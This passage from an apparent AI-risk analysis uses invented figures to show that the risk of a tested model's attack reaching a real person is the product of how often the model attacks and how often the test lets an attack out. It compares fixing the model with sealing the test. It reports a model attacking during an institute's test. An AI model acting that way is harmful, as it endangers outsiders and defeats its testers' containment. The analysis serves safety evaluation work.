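It is tempting to ask what share of such an incident was the model's fault. For causes that act separately, the question has an answer. If one laboratory has three accidents a year and another has one, the first causes three quarters of them. But in the institute's test, the attack reached a real person only because the model attacked and the connection was open. The chance of an incident like this is one probability multiplied by another:

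chance that the model attacks × chance that an attack gets out

Invented figures show what this does to shares:

| Risk per run | Well-sealed test (1 attack in 10 gets out) | Open test (1 in 2 gets out) |
|---|---|---|
| Better model (attacks in 2% of runs) | 0.2% | 1% |
| Worse model (attacks in 20% of runs) | 2% | 10% |

Switching from the better model to the worse one in the well-sealed test adds 1.8 percentage points of risk. Opening the test while keeping the better model adds 0.8, and making both changes adds 9.8. The 7.2 points beyond the sum of the separate effects arise only from the combination, so any rule for dividing them between the model and the test would be arbitrary.

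Starting from a risk of 10%, a better model alone would remove 90% of the danger, and a better seal alone would remove 80%. These percentages add up to 170%, so they cannot be shares of the blame. The effects of the prize for speed and the hazard externality are similarly difficult to separate in Gan's race model.

Bales also warns against counting the same harm twice when several harms interact. Sienicki and Sienicki go further and argue that no single formula, whether it adds or multiplies, fits every route to catastrophe. For example, someone could misuse a model that has almost no autonomy, so a formula that multiplied by autonomy would wrongly put that risk near zero.

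Researchers can compare the effects of changing each cause, as long as they state the starting point. In the table's worst case, halving the model's rate of attack would cut the risk from 10% to 5%, while sealing the test would cut it to 2%. If the test were already sealed, halving the rate of attack would cut the risk by only one more percentage point. The effort each change takes also matters. A testing team might be able to close a connection in an afternoon, whereas retraining a model could take months and only its developer could do it.

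A systemic factor can also affect both numbers at once. If a later deadline gave the developer time to halve the rate of attack and the testers time to halve the share that got out, the risk would fall from 10% to 2.5%. This is a good reason to look for causes outside the model, provided that someone can move the deadline and people use the extra time for safety.

Whether it is better to improve the model or seal the institute's test also depends on who is to be protected. Sealing the test would protect strangers while the institute tests this model and later ones, but it would not protect people affected by customers who use this model with an internet connection. An improvement to the model would reach all of those customers.
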